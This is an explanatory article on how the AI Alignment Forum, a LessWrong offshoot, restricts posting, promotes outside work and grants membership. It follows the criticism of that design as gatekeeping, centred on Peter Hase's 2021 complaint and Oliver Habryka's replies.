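# How the AI Alignment Forum Grants Posting Rights and Membership, and the Charge of Gatekeeping

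## What the Alignment Forum is and why it was built with restricted posting

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for research on AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. Anyone can read it, but only a small group of full members can post and comment without review. It launched in 2018 as an offshoot of LessWrong, a larger public forum on reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. People have complained about the restriction since the site was in testing, and some critics see it as gatekeeping.

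One team at Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that depends largely on donations, builds and runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the team's guide to the Alignment Forum, explains that the two sites share a codebase, a database and user accounts. Everything on the Alignment Forum is automatically crossposted to LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if someone with the right to do so promotes it. The Alignment Forum is therefore a subset of LessWrong, with its own web address and its own karma, the score that content and users receive from votes.

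A researcher whom the Alignment Forum turns away can still publish on LessWrong, subject to that site's moderation, and full members can read and answer the work there. The researcher loses only a place in the smaller collection that specialists follow, and the label that comes with it. Even on the Alignment Forum, most contributors were not full members as of August 2021. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, while the team still put the number of full members at 50 to 100.

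### The 2015 predecessor

Restricted posting is older than the Alignment Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of safe AI, had already built the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. According to Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about such topics on LessWrong. MIRI wanted a venue that was focused enough for mathematical collaboration but that strangers could still find and join.

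LessWrong had proved an awkward place to send academics. MIRI explained in *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), a LessWrong post, that those who went there for the decision theory wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Benja Fallenstein gave a more technical reason in *Welcome!* (2014). MIRI had results that were not especially hard to write up but were hard to motivate for outsiders, so each needed a lot of context before it could stand alone as a report. MIRI could skip that context when writing for readers who already knew the background assumptions. At this stage anyone could read the forum, but only invited people could write on it.

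The invitation rule met an objection early. A LessWrong user pointed out that it departed from MathOverflow, the question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and advised MIRI to be clear about why it was doing things differently from the most successful site of the kind. The reply was that the two sites had different purposes. But the organisers also took advice from MathOverflow's founders, Anton Geraschenko and David Zureick-Brown, and when MIRI launched the forum publicly in March 2015, after several months of private use, they had planned a tiered system in the spirit of MathOverflow's:

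1. A non-member signed in with a Facebook account, a requirement meant to keep out spam, and posted a link to work hosted elsewhere. Only members and the person who had posted the link could see it.
2. Once one member had Liked the link, members could reply to it.
3. A second Like from a member made it visible to every visitor.
4. A non-member who had linked to a few good pieces of their own received an invitation to become a member, with the right to post, comment and Like.

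Only members could Like anything, so two of them had to approve a non-member's work before the public saw it. The lower threshold for replies let a member who found something useful answer its author without waiting for a colleague to agree. The fourth step helped newcomers most, because it tied membership to a fairly concrete record. But the organisers still had to judge what counted as good, and they said the details would change as the community grew.

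The forum also limited posting by subject. Its guidelines discouraged posts on general advances in machine learning, effective altruism, existential risk and "non-technical philosophizing". After reading an earlier version of the list, one LessWrong user called the result an ivory tower and declined to take part. The user argued that safety research could not be separated from work on real AI systems, and that researchers had nowhere else to discuss practical safety. A MIRI researcher replied that the forum would welcome a post on whether deep learning could learn human values, but not one on how well it did on standard tasks. This did not rebut the user's main point, since MIRI did intend to start from theory.

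### The 2018 design

By 2018 the old forum's narrow scope had become a reason to replace it. The LessWrong team and the people behind the MIRI site wanted researchers with different approaches to talk to one another, not only those working on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents. The old software was also hard to maintain and made it difficult to bring in new people. The team announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference guide. The new forum absorbed the old one's content, and old links redirected to it.

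The Alignment Forum did not keep the two-Like rule. During the beta, a small number of administrators invited members, and the team left open how it would choose them afterwards. At launch, the team said the forum had 50 to 100 members from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, along with their collaborators, and that it would expand membership rarely and slowly. Outsiders could apply through a short form, and the software would recommend frequent contributors to the moderators for membership.

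The team also planned to appoint one moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, with the power to invite members, because it thought researchers knew their field and colleagues better than the site's designers did. It seems to have done this only in part. The team said in its launch FAQ that it would add the moderators' names once it had confirmed them, but the FAQ still doesn't list them. The team's later list of people who could move LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum includes researchers from MIRI, CHAI and DeepMind, though apparently nobody then at OpenAI, and moving posts is a different power from inviting members. By 2021, *Welcome & FAQ!* described an independent board that oversaw major decisions and included representatives of major alignment organisations and some unaffiliated members, but it did not name them. Outside researchers therefore gained some say over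 the site, but there is no public confirmation that each of the four organisations ever had its own moderator with invitation powers.

### The reasons given for a closed door

In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, presented the design as a compromise that most scientific fields have to make. Specialists need to talk to others who share their background, but a field also needs public discussion so that ideas spread and unknown people can prove themselves. The Alignment Forum was for the specialists, and newcomers could comment on the same posts on LessWrong and hope that researchers noticed. The team added that no existing blog or forum suited discussion among the 50 to 100 people working in the field, and that it was unclear what a writer could treat as common knowledge on the sites that did host discussion.

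The team gave that range for both the number of people in the field and the number of members. By the team's count, the Alignment Forum of 2018 could include nearly everyone who worked on alignment, so restricted posting excluded few established researchers. The range for members was the same in 2021, when the team was telling professional alignment researchers that their job alone would not qualify them. The rule had at first separated the field from the public, but it had begun to exclude some people within the field too.

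The team also argued that an online forum allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review than a journal or conference, where it said it might have put its effort two decades earlier. This is a fair reason to choose a forum over a journal, but it does little to justify restricted posting, since an open forum is just as fast and can draw on more reviewers. The restriction has to rest on the argument that specialists with a shared background will write more, and more frankly, if they don't have to explain the basics or sift through weak replies.

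For the launch, the team arranged three series of posts to introduce newcomers to the field, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI and *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah of CHAI, and released about one post a day. In a fundraising appeal of December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure repeated its estimate that learning the field from public material in 2017 had been practically impossible or had taken more than 200 hours, whereas by 2020 a reader could get an introduction to the field from 20 to 30 hours with the best LessWrong content. It also quoted Shah's verdict from 2020 that the Alignment Forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". These are rough guesses from an organisation asking for money and from Shah, who wrote one of the series. They also concern reading, which was open to everyone, so they neither strengthen nor weaken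 the case for restricted posting.

### What the beta survey found

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta and received 34 responses. Most questions asked how often respondents would want to see a given type of post if the site showed them one post a day, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research in the style of MIRI or CHAI averaged 4.4, machine-learning research in the style of OpenAI or DeepMind 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods 4.1. Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and clever technical ideas unrelated to alignment each averaged 2.2. The invitees wanted the broader mix of research that the new site promised, and they cared more about topic than formality.

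On one question, respondents rated from 0 to 6 whether the integration with LessWrong would lead them to contribute less or more, with 3 meaning that it did not matter. The mean was 3.7, the median was 3, and one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered in whole numbers, these figures mean that at least 17 people chose 3, so at least half were indifferent and at most 16 expected to contribute more.

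The survey cannot show much beyond that. Everyone who answered already had an invitation, so it left out the researchers and LessWrong users who had none. The team did not report how many people it had asked, so those who disliked the plan may simply not have replied. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour when they said that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. *Welcome & FAQ!* gives totals that work out at roughly two posts and nine comments a day over nearly three years, but several hundred people wrote those, so the totals do not test the forecast. The reported questions also did not cover the restriction itself, and a respondent could welcome the link to LessWrong while still thinking that the Alignment Forum should let more people post, or fewer.

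### The objection about status

People missing from the survey commented elsewhere. Under the beta announcement on LessWrong, one user complained that the new design made "status stratification" on the site even more explicit. LessWrong would display the Alignment Forum's marks and scores, labeled with the Greek letter omega, beside its own. Only people the moderators had approved could earn them or cast the votes that determined the scores. The user wrote that if the site had to rank people, it could at least hide the ranking from those at the bottom. They were more favorable to the broader idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialist topics, and asked for a way to hide alignment posts from uninterested readers.

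Replies to the last request mentioned that GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, had just added a separate view for Alignment Forum posts. Another user imagined everybody defining their own karma scores and filters, with the Alignment Forum as one filter among many. Nobody in the thread answered the complaint about status. When someone else asked whether Alignment Forum authors would ever see comments left on LessWrong, the team said that it was still working out the best approach, and that authors had asked for those comments to be easier to find. The announcement has 35 comments on LessWrong and 17 on the Alignment Forum. The 17 are about typesetting and software bugs, so a researcher who read only the Alignment Forum would not have seen the objections.

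After the launch, another critic developed the point, arguing that the badges, separate karma and application process mark full members as officially approved experts, and that people track status whether they mean to or not. The critic expected this to cause some subtle distortion, partly because the list of members seemed to represent one viewpoint better than the field as a whole. A separate worry was that the team's liking for cash prizes on questions might create an environment driven by prizes and erode the field's habit of cooperating and sharing ideas.

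The team's reason for the separate score was to show what technical researchers in particular thought of a piece of work, which is useful to a reader who cannot judge the mathematics. The score is also very hard to separate from status, because marking some people's judgement as important implies that everyone else's counts for less. Hiding the scores on LessWrong would have softened that effect there, but it would also have withheld the information from the newcomers who had most use for it. It is harder to say how much harm the marks do, because neither critic offered more than an impression and the team did not ask about it in its survey. The team kept the marks, and in November 2026 *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong author's running page of short notes, still displayed the Alignment Forum label and an omega score next to the ordinary one.

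## How a post or comment reaches the Alignment Forum

A full member's post appears on the Alignment Forum at once. Everything else appears there because a full member or a moderator (the team also says "admin") let it in, or because a member replied to it. The team has changed the details several times since 2018, and its descriptions are not always consistent.

The Alignment Forum has never published a detailed standard for which posts and comments it accepts. *Welcome & FAQ!* offers the rule of thumb that a thought is welcome if the writer would bring it up at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab. This gives an outsider a fair idea of the right subject and tone, but not of how good a post has to be.

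### Direct posts by full members

Full members have been able to post and comment directly, without review, since the beta of July 2018.

When a post is crossposted, LessWrong readers see the whole discussion, but Alignment Forum readers see only part of it. The team's LessWrong post *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explained that anyone with an account could comment on the LessWrong copy, while only members could comment on the Alignment Forum, and their comments also went to LessWrong.

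### Promotion from LessWrong

The team has given at least three accounts of who can promote other people's work:

- **July 2018:** An administrator could tag a LessWrong comment that added something to an Alignment Forum discussion. The team had also copied over some LessWrong posts that seemed to fit.
- **October 2018:** In the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, the team said that members could promote any LessWrong post or comment. Another answer in the same FAQ gave the job to moderators.
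- **October 2019:** Someone answering a complaint explained that any member could move a comment, but that only eight people could move a post. Other members could suggest posts to them.
- **2021:** An administrator, and then the team in its August FAQ, again said that every full member could promote both posts and comments.

The team may have narrowed the power to promote posts after the launch and widened it again later, or the launch FAQ may never have matched the software. Either way, a LessWrong author who read the FAQ in 2019 would have thought that 50 to 100 people had this power, when only eight did.

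When someone promotes an author's work to the Alignment Forum, the author keeps ownership of it and can answer comments directly there, but only on that work. For a time, co-authors did not have this right. When a co-author objected in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a public complaint from 2021, an administrator called this a bug and promised to fix it within the week.

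During the beta, once an administrator had tagged one of a LessWrong user's comments, that user could also vote on Alignment Forum comments and threads and begin to earn Alignment Forum karma, though not necessarily post. The team did not repeat this rule in the launch FAQ or the 2021 FAQ, and it had warned that all the beta's features might change.

Neither FAQ mentions asking authors for permission before promoting their work, or a way for them to decline. Other people can therefore build an author's Alignment Forum profile item by item, without the author helping to choose what goes in it.

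### Replies that bring a comment with them

Comments can also reach the Alignment Forum automatically. According to the 2019 explanation, when a member writes an Alignment Forum reply to a comment that exists only on LessWrong, the software moves that comment across too. Otherwise, Alignment Forum readers would see the reply without the comment it answers. The person explaining the system thought most promoted comments arrived because somebody wanted to reply to them.

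If so, an outsider's comment on the Alignment Forum shows that a member found it worth answering, not necessarily that the member thought it was good. A member who replies to correct a mistaken comment also promotes it. Comments therefore have an advantage over posts, since a member can promote one by replying, without deciding whether it deserves promotion.

In 2021 an administrator recommended that non-members comment on the LessWrong copy of a post and leave it to others to move the comments to the Alignment Forum. The administrator said, without giving figures, that relevant, high-quality comments usually got there within a day, and that non-members could think of LessWrong as "a public moderation queue".

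### The review queue

In August 2021 the team let non-members submit work on the Alignment Forum itself, having earlier resisted the idea because of the moderation work it would create. A submission goes through these steps:

1. The non-member writes a post or comment on the Alignment Forum, where a notice explains the terms.
2. The software publishes the submission on LessWrong immediately. Anyone can read and discuss it there, and the author can edit it.
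3. The submission enters the review queue. The author can see pending items on their own profile page, as Bloom, in *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the message that follows a submission, points out.
4. The moderators accept or reject it within three days.
5. If they reject it, they give the author an explanation of at least one sentence. The submission stays on LessWrong either way.

The notice in the first step begins by telling non-members that they are not full members. Commenters on the 2021 complaint had disagreed about whether confused users had only themselves to blame, given that the team kept an FAQ pinned to the front page. Several replied that people don't read manuals, and one full member who had read many posts on the site had never noticed the FAQ. One of them suggested a pop-up when somebody tries to post, which is roughly what the notice is.

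Immediate publication on LessWrong makes the wait matter much less. An author can get replies on the first day and keeps those readers even if the post is rejected. But authors cannot use the queue to publish on the Alignment Forum alone, which matters to anyone who would rather not have their work on LessWrong.

The team says in its FAQ that it uses the reaction on LessWrong to help it decide whether to accept a submission, and that a submission is probably a good fit if several members are already discussing it there. A post by an unknown author may have no such discussion after three days. The moderators still have to look at it, which is a real improvement, but they have less evidence in its favour than they would for a post by somebody members already follow.

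The published terms provide no way to appeal. They also do not include the acceptance rate or how often the team meets the three-day limit, so an outsider can check the promise only by submitting something.

### Asking about an existing post

An author who has already published a post on LessWrong can ask the team to consider it, by email or through Intercom, the site's chat button. This option has been in the FAQ since August 2021. Unlike the queue, it has no published deadline and no promise of an explanation.

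Earlier that year, an administrator had described a more definite process, in which a user posts to LessWrong, waits a day, then asks, and can expect a clear answer within 24 hours. The administrator was receiving one or two such requests a month and could easily have handled ten times as many. The researcher who had made the complaint had never realised that the button opened a chat.

### Who can do what

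The table covers only Alignment Forum rights. Registered users can post, comment and vote on LessWrong, subject to its own screening of newcomers.

| | Read | Comment | Vote | Suggest a post | Promote | Post without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| LessWrong user | Yes | Through promotion or the queue | No | Own posts, by asking the team (2021) | No | No |
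| Author with one promoted item | Yes | Directly under that item, otherwise as for a LessWrong user | Yes under the July 2018 rule for comments | Own posts, by asking the team (2021) | No | No |
| Full member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (2019) | Comments only (2019), posts and comments (2018 and 2021 FAQs) | Yes |
| Moderator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can promote it directly | Posts and comments | Yes |

In November 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still displayed the 2021 wording on members' powers, promotion, direct submission and requests about existing posts. The FAQ still included the three-day limit and the one-sentence explanation in August 2026. There is no similar confirmation for the voting right of July 2018, or for the automatic promotion of comments and the restricted list of promoters described in 2019.

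Even the rules still posted in the FAQ may not describe how the team now handles the queue, because the team has done little to keep the FAQ up to date. Readers have complained that its introductory reading list contains nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and people replying beneath it have admitted that an update is overdue.

### The October 2019 complaint

On 4 October 2019 Oliver Habryka, of what is now Lightcone Infrastructure, opened *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019) for small questions and early ideas. A LessWrong author who was not a full member of the Alignment Forum complained there that the selection of their work on the Forum seemed haphazard. This was almost certainly Issa Rice, who posts as riceissa, because the complaint mentions "my comparison of decision theories post" and riceissa (2019) had published *Comparison of decision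 theories* that March.

Rice wanted the team either to explain how it chose what to promote or to give Rice more control, and was willing to apply for full membership to get that control. If the team did neither, Rice wanted it to remove all of Rice's promoted work from the Alignment Forum. Rice worried that visitors to the profile there would judge Rice's alignment research from a sample that Rice had not chosen.

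The first person to reply listed the eight people who could move posts: Scott Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, Abram Demski, Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, and the users Vaniver, Vika and ricraz. Vaniver usually handled suggestions from other members and had the final say on what moved. The respondent also guessed that Rice was mainly puzzled about comments, and explained the automatic route.

Rice was more puzzled about posts. The decision theory comparison was the only one on the Alignment Forum, but Rice considered three others more relevant because they made new claims or encouraged other people to make them. One was about deliberation, and the other two were questions, one about iterative approaches to alignment and one about coordination between AI projects. Rice did not know why they were absent. Perhaps every moderator had looked at them and decided they did not belong, or perhaps the moderators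 had overlooked them because they were busy or a title had put them off.

The person who had given the list thought the second explanation was more likely, said the team could probably do better, and promised to ask Vaniver. Another participant said they promoted posts to the Alignment Forum "pretty haphazardly" and were not sure they had ever promoted one they hadn't known about before it went up.

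That last remark is more troubling than the admission that posts got lost. If a promoter picks only from posts they have heard about in advance, an author who shares drafts with the promoter has a much better chance than a stranger with an equally good post. The remark describes only one person's habits, and it doesn't show that the others worked the same way or that anyone meant to favour friends. Still, few people were responsible for noticing posts, and at least one of them was not looking very hard, even though the team had told newcomers in 2018 that they could prove themselves on LessWrong and hope that researchers noticed.

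Eight people could move posts, but suggestions mostly went through one of them, and nobody in the exchange described a duty to read everything on LessWrong. By 2021 many more people could promote posts, since every full member had that power, but no one was responsible for doing so. One commenter on the 2021 complaint had not thought of a LessWrong post as a submission to the Alignment Forum, because people didn't seem to be making a considered decision about whether to promote it.

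Reaching the Alignment Forum did not guarantee attention either. In the same October thread, another researcher reposted a new research direction because the site's main feed left out brief notes, called "shortform" posts, and people might have missed it.

Rice got an explanation, but neither reply addressed the request to remove the promoted work. About six years later, the decision theory comparison still carried the Alignment Forum label, with an omega score of 24 beside its ordinary karma of 80. In August 2021, Rice and other non-members gained more control, because they could now submit a post to the moderators and require an answer.

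### Telling rejection from oversight

As a hypothetical illustration of what the queue changed, suppose that non-members publish 20 posts on LessWrong that would suit the Alignment Forum. The moderators open 12 of them and promote 10. The forum misses the other ten, two because the moderators rejected them and eight because the moderators never saw them.

All ten authors see only that their post is on LessWrong without the Alignment Forum label. They don't know the totals, so they can't work out that an unpromoted post had an 8 in 10 chance of having gone unseen. They would see the same thing if the moderators had opened all 20 posts and rejected these ten. But an author whose post went unseen should ask somebody to read it, while an author whose post the moderators rejected should probably revise it or move on.

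The moderators don't know much more. They can reconsider the two posts they rejected, but they have no list of the eight they missed.

Now suppose that all ten authors submit their posts to the queue, so the moderators also read the eight they hadn't seen. If they accept those at the same rate as before, 10 out of 12, they take six or seven. The number might well be lower, because the posts that moderators open unprompted are likely to be more promising or by people they know. Every author whose post is rejected is told of the decision and given at least a sentence explaining it.

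The queue is good at catching posts that the moderators overlooked, but it does much less for the two posts they had already misjudged. The moderators may misjudge them again, and one sentence may be too little for the author to show them where they went wrong.

Submission also helps only authors who use it. If four of the eight overlooked authors submit their posts, the other four are in the same position as Rice in 2019. When the team published the new rules, a reader suggested mentioning the change in the FAQ's title, so that people who saw it on LessWrong would know they could now submit work. Someone replied, agreeing that this was perhaps worth the extra words "for now". In August 2026 the title, *Welcome & FAQ!*, did not mention the change.

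## How full membership is granted, and the researcher who was refused it

The review queue lets non-members submit work, but it doesn't make them members. The team has no fixed criteria for membership. *Welcome & FAQ!* advises people to write plenty of great alignment content, post it on LessWrong and join discussions there. Administrators watch both sites, and someone whose contributions keep reaching the Alignment Forum may well get an offer of membership. A job in alignment is not enough, even for someone doing really great work. The team expects to make an offer only once several existing members are excited about that person's work.

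Applicants can't easily tell whether they meet this standard, because they can't see how excited members are about their work, and the FAQ has no examples of records that got people in. The standard also favours research areas that members already follow.

In November 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still displayed this wording and the figure of 50 to 100 members from its launch FAQ. The field has grown a lot since the launch, so the figure is unlikely to be a recent count. The FAQ also doesn't give the number of people the team invites each year.

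### Three paths a moderator described

An earlier comment by a moderator is more concrete. Before a blogging day at MIRI's summer fellowship, the moderator had gone through a batch of old applications and approved three or four people. One newly approved member asked why, because others wanted to know what it took. The moderator described three usual paths:

- writing good comments on LessWrong and having them promoted
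- doing alignment work that the moderator knows by the author's name and thinks is good
- coming to an event whose attendees the team thinks should get membership

Anyone can try the first path, but the other two depend on already being known to the moderators or getting into the right event. The moderator expected mostly to read a candidate's comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to explain what made a comment helpful. Another user didn't want fixed criteria either, but thought more detail would give people something to work towards.

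The moderator also admitted that for a while nobody had been paying active attention to promoting content or adding members. The same problem came up again in 2021.

### Peter Hase's three applications

Peter Hase was a PhD student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who worked on interpretability. In August 2020 he began a review of the field. Owen Shen of the University of California, San Diego, joined him, and was already a full member of the Alignment Forum. Hase applied for membership twice that year through the Forum's website. He heard nothing after the first application, so he included more about his research and his PhD in the second, but again heard nothing.

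In December Shen contacted Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, on Facebook Messenger. Pace suggested that Shen and Hase publish the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it. They declined because Shen could post it on the Alignment Forum directly. Hase then applied a third time, explaining the collaboration, and got no reply. Shen wrote to Pace again a week before publication, and Hase learned only then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team decided to add them. The team offered to list Hase as a co-author and to promote his comments from LessWrong.

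Shen posted the review, *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (2021), on 9 April. Hase's name was on it, but he couldn't answer comments there, so Shen handled the comments, typos and revisions. Rohin Shah, an established member, commented that the post was great and recommended reading it.

A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed anything. A moderator replied that they would not make Hase a member, and that he would get as much attention on LessWrong, where most of his posts would be promoted anyway. Nobody, it then turned out, was responsible for adding members. The moderator promised to ask the team, but soon said they were too busy for a few weeks and suggested trying someone else. Hase instead published a complaint on LessWrong on 4 June 2021, titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*.

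Oliver Habryka apologised in a long reply. He explained that the team did not answer applications individually but consulted them when it next decided whom to invite. The form did warn that the team accepted very few people. Habryka attributed the slow responses mostly to Messenger, where Pace, busy with other projects, had read Shen's requests as casual chat. He recommended the Intercom chat instead, but Shen had disabled its button years earlier and forgotten about it.

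Habryka's explanation accounts for the slow conversation with Pace, but Hase had sent all three applications through the site's form, and the team had never planned to answer applications sent that way. Hase had expected a response after submitting something called an application, as most people would.

### Hase's four concerns and Habryka's replies

Hase said the episode did not trouble him much personally. He was more worried about its effect on the field, including the quality of discussion. He accepted that the Alignment Forum needed a standard for admission, but as far as he could tell it had been closed to new members for at least six months, and he suspected it was missing people who would have contributed well.

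Habryka replied that almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because nearly every open forum online is poor. For them the restriction was "almost the full value-add". It also made people more comfortable linking to the site, since they could assume visitors would see only good material.

The team's case depends heavily on this claim, but the public evidence for it is thin. Habryka gave no numbers, and the questions the team reported from its 2018 survey did not cover it. In the same reply, he said that many of the researchers the team most wanted were already checking LessWrong often, and that it had one of the best comment sections on the internet. LessWrong is an open forum with active moderation. The researchers may have meant that they wouldn't join a typical open forum, so it is unclear whether they would have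 refused a well-moderated one.

Hase also feared for the field's reputation among academics. He wrote that candidates for professorships still kept long-term AI safety out of their job talks because talking about it would lose them the offer, except maybe at Berkeley. He expected academics to take the field even less seriously if they learned that its forum was closed to most of industry and academia. Habryka was not very worried, because he thought most academic discussion happened in closed venues anyway. He thought the Alignment Forum had made the field's discussion more public, and he asked which other fields had anything similar without very high standards for membership.

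Hase also found it strange to use LessWrong as a stepping stone. He thought of it as a site about rationality, expected most newcomers to do the same, and did not want his review to appear only there. Habryka answered that getting people to check several sites is very hard. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to keep enough participants, and he expected this one would have failed too without LessWrong. Hase found that plausible, but he still imagined telling colleagues about a great AI safety forum where they could take part only by posting on a rationality forum and hoping somebody moved the post, and then having to explain what rationality was.

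Hase and Habryka came closest to agreeing about politics. LessWrong featured essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Hase described as a culture-war figure because of the New York Times. Hase thought that calling oneself a rationalist now carried political meaning, and that AI safety would struggle to win support if it became as politicised as climate change, though he admitted he might be worrying too much. Habryka called this a valid concern. The team had discussed it at length with people before the launch and decided that the link with LessWrong was worth the risk.

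Hase suggested loosening that link by giving the Alignment Forum two channels, one for members and one for new posters. Members could then promote work without leaving the site. Habryka worried about losing participants and thought LessWrong's culture was good for alignment research, but his main concern was a lack of staff. The team was already "kind of swamped", and he was struggling to manage it at its current size. He wanted a small team dedicated to the Alignment Forum and would be more willing to reconsider its relationship with LessWrong once he had one.

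### Membership as curating

Habryka justified the high bar mainly on the grounds that any member can promote other people's work. He therefore considered a member more like a curator than an author, and compared the role to sitting on a conference committee or editing a journal. The team almost never invited anyone unless it trusted them a lot and they had a long record of alignment work it considered good.

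Hase called this "a huge shift" in how he understood membership. He pointed out that the criterion was clearer and stricter than anything on the application form. He did not object to a bar that high, but he asked for an acceptance rate or examples of successful records, partly so that the Alignment Forum would not look like an old boys' club.

Most members seem to have rarely used their power to promote posts and comments. One had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and was surprised to hear that members were supposed to be curators. Habryka replied that a few users did almost all the promoting, but that the team still had to be careful because any member could promote a lot. The moderator who had described the three paths had also given a different account of membership, in which the main benefit was posting and commenting without approval. That moderator planned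 to judge candidates by their own comments, which tests them as authors rather than as curators.

The team could have let more researchers post without also letting them promote. In 2019 only eight people could move posts to the Alignment Forum, so the software already supported different permissions for different members. The curation argument is a good reason to be careful about who can promote, but a much weaker reason to stop a researcher from commenting.

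Hase asked whether his record met the standard. Habryka said the team had considered it and decided that it did not yet, although the review was great. Hase would probably need more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But Habryka admitted that the moderators might have "a particular blindspot" about interpretability, which he called transparency work. It was easier to publish in ordinary computer science journals than agent foundations work, so the moderators missed much of it. Habryka had recently come to think it more important, and said he might later feel silly for having thought Hase fell short.

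That admission makes the refusal hard to defend as a judgement of Hase's work. Hase may still have fallen short of the standard for membership, but the moderators were not well placed to tell. Moderators who don't follow a subfield won't recognise the names in it, and people who can publish in journals have less reason to build up a record on LessWrong.

### Open to read, to submit and to join

Much of the argument arose because Hase and Habryka used the word "closed" differently. Hase meant that an ordinary person had no working way to become a member. Habryka was thinking more about whether people could read the discussion and get their work into it.

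| | Alignment Forum in June 2021 | Alignment Forum from August 2021 | Typical computer science conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** | Anyone | Anyone | Often free |
| **Submit** | Through LessWrong, with no guaranteed decision | Directly, with a promised decision | Anyone, with a decision |
| **Join** | By invitation | By invitation | Organisers choose the committee and reviewers |

Nobody disputed that the Alignment Forum was open to readers, but Habryka and Hase disagreed about how easy it was to submit work. Habryka argued that writing a LessWrong post, and perhaps messaging an administrator, was much less trouble than submitting to a journal. Hase replied that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his review onto the Alignment Forum. Both could be right. A conference paper takes more work, but its author knows where to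 send it and eventually gets an answer, whereas before the queue was introduced, LessWrong authors had to know to ask for one.

The website made this harder to work out. Visitors who weren't logged in saw a comment box. If they wrote a comment, pressed submit and then logged in with a non-member account, the box disappeared and they had no obvious way to recover the text. Logged-in non-members saw a message that an administrator had to approve them, but weren't told that they could comment on LessWrong. Steven Byrnes, who posted on the Alignment Forum, planned to end some of his posts with an email address and a link to the LessWrong copy so that outsiders could respond. Habryka said the disappearing box was a bug and promised to fix it.

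Shah agreed with Habryka about how open the Alignment Forum really was, but not about how academics would see it. Anyone can submit to a conference, whereas the Alignment Forum seemed to accept posts only from members. Shah could think of two replies to an academic who made that comparison:

- The Alignment Forum is more like the private conversations researchers have at a conference. But outsiders wouldn't know that, and it was a poor description of Hase's review, which was close to a publishable literature survey.
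- Conferences are less open than they look, because authors have to follow norms that only insiders know and that often have little to do with quality. But most academics don't accept this.

Even Shah, one of the eight people who could move posts in 2019, had not thought of a LessWrong post as a submission, so an outsider could hardly have been expected to know that it was one.

Habryka's comparison with a conference committee fits the power to promote, but it fits joining less well, because a researcher doesn't need to be on the committee to answer questions about their own paper or ask about someone else's. Hase wanted to post and comment directly where the discussion was happening. Habryka's promised fix for the co-author bug would let Hase answer comments on his own review, but he would still need approval to join discussions of other people's work. He could join those discussions on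 LessWrong, where people might reply at once, which is more than most journals offer. But researchers who read only the Alignment Forum would miss his comments unless someone promoted them.

Abram Demski, who had been involved in the design, partly changed his mind. He explained that the standard for membership was high and opaque "by necessity" because it was difficult to know who was suitable. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but he now thought this was obviously not working very well. He still feared that opening the site would bring in many poor posts and, especially, poor comments. He also thought it would be easier to open the site later than to restrict it again, which would mean deciding whom to remove. After reading more of the thread, he was "fairly swayed" that the Alignment Forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but he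 didn't know how to do that without too much extra work.

### Trial memberships and the queue

Hase had suggested trial periods as one way to let people in while keeping standards high. Habryka said the team had considered them before the launch, but almost everyone it consulted had had bad experiences with such systems. Trials need a lot of moderation, and people hate having things taken away. He remembered feeling frustrated when an internship ended without a job offer, even though the organisation had told him not to expect one. He expected some rejected members to attack the team publicly.

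Habryka also argued that a failed trial would shut people out of the discussion completely. That would be true if the Alignment Forum were a separate website, but people who failed could still have commented through LessWrong, as non-members already did. Hase accepted that trials might make people feel worse, but he was suspicious of communities that refused to try them. Refusing suggested to him that a community was unhealthy or didn't want to grow, and he expected other researchers to react the same way.

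Habryka also objected to a submission queue because, in an ordinary queue, nobody can reply to a post until a moderator approves it, and an author may spend dozens of hours writing before learning that the post was rejected. He thought that rejecting posts without giving reasons would make people angry, and that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. On LessWrong, authors got readers immediately and could treat promotion as a bonus. Habryka conceded that this was a bad deal for people like Hase who saw little value in posting there, since they put in the same work with even less certainty than a journal would give.

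Contrary to Habryka, Hase thought people would resent having no recourse more than having a little, provided the team was clear about how much to expect. For example, if the team went from giving no reason for a rejection to giving a one-sentence reason on request, some users might complain that the sentence was too short, but Hase found it hard to see why they would be angrier than when they got no reason.

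By the end of the exchange, Habryka had himself outlined a queue in which an administrator would review each submission within three business days. He thought the team could probably handle this and give feedback, and planned to reverse the change if it couldn't. He considered letting authors choose to publish on the Alignment Forum or nowhere, but thought that would be messy. The simpler version, without that option, had the drawback of tying the site more closely to LessWrong.

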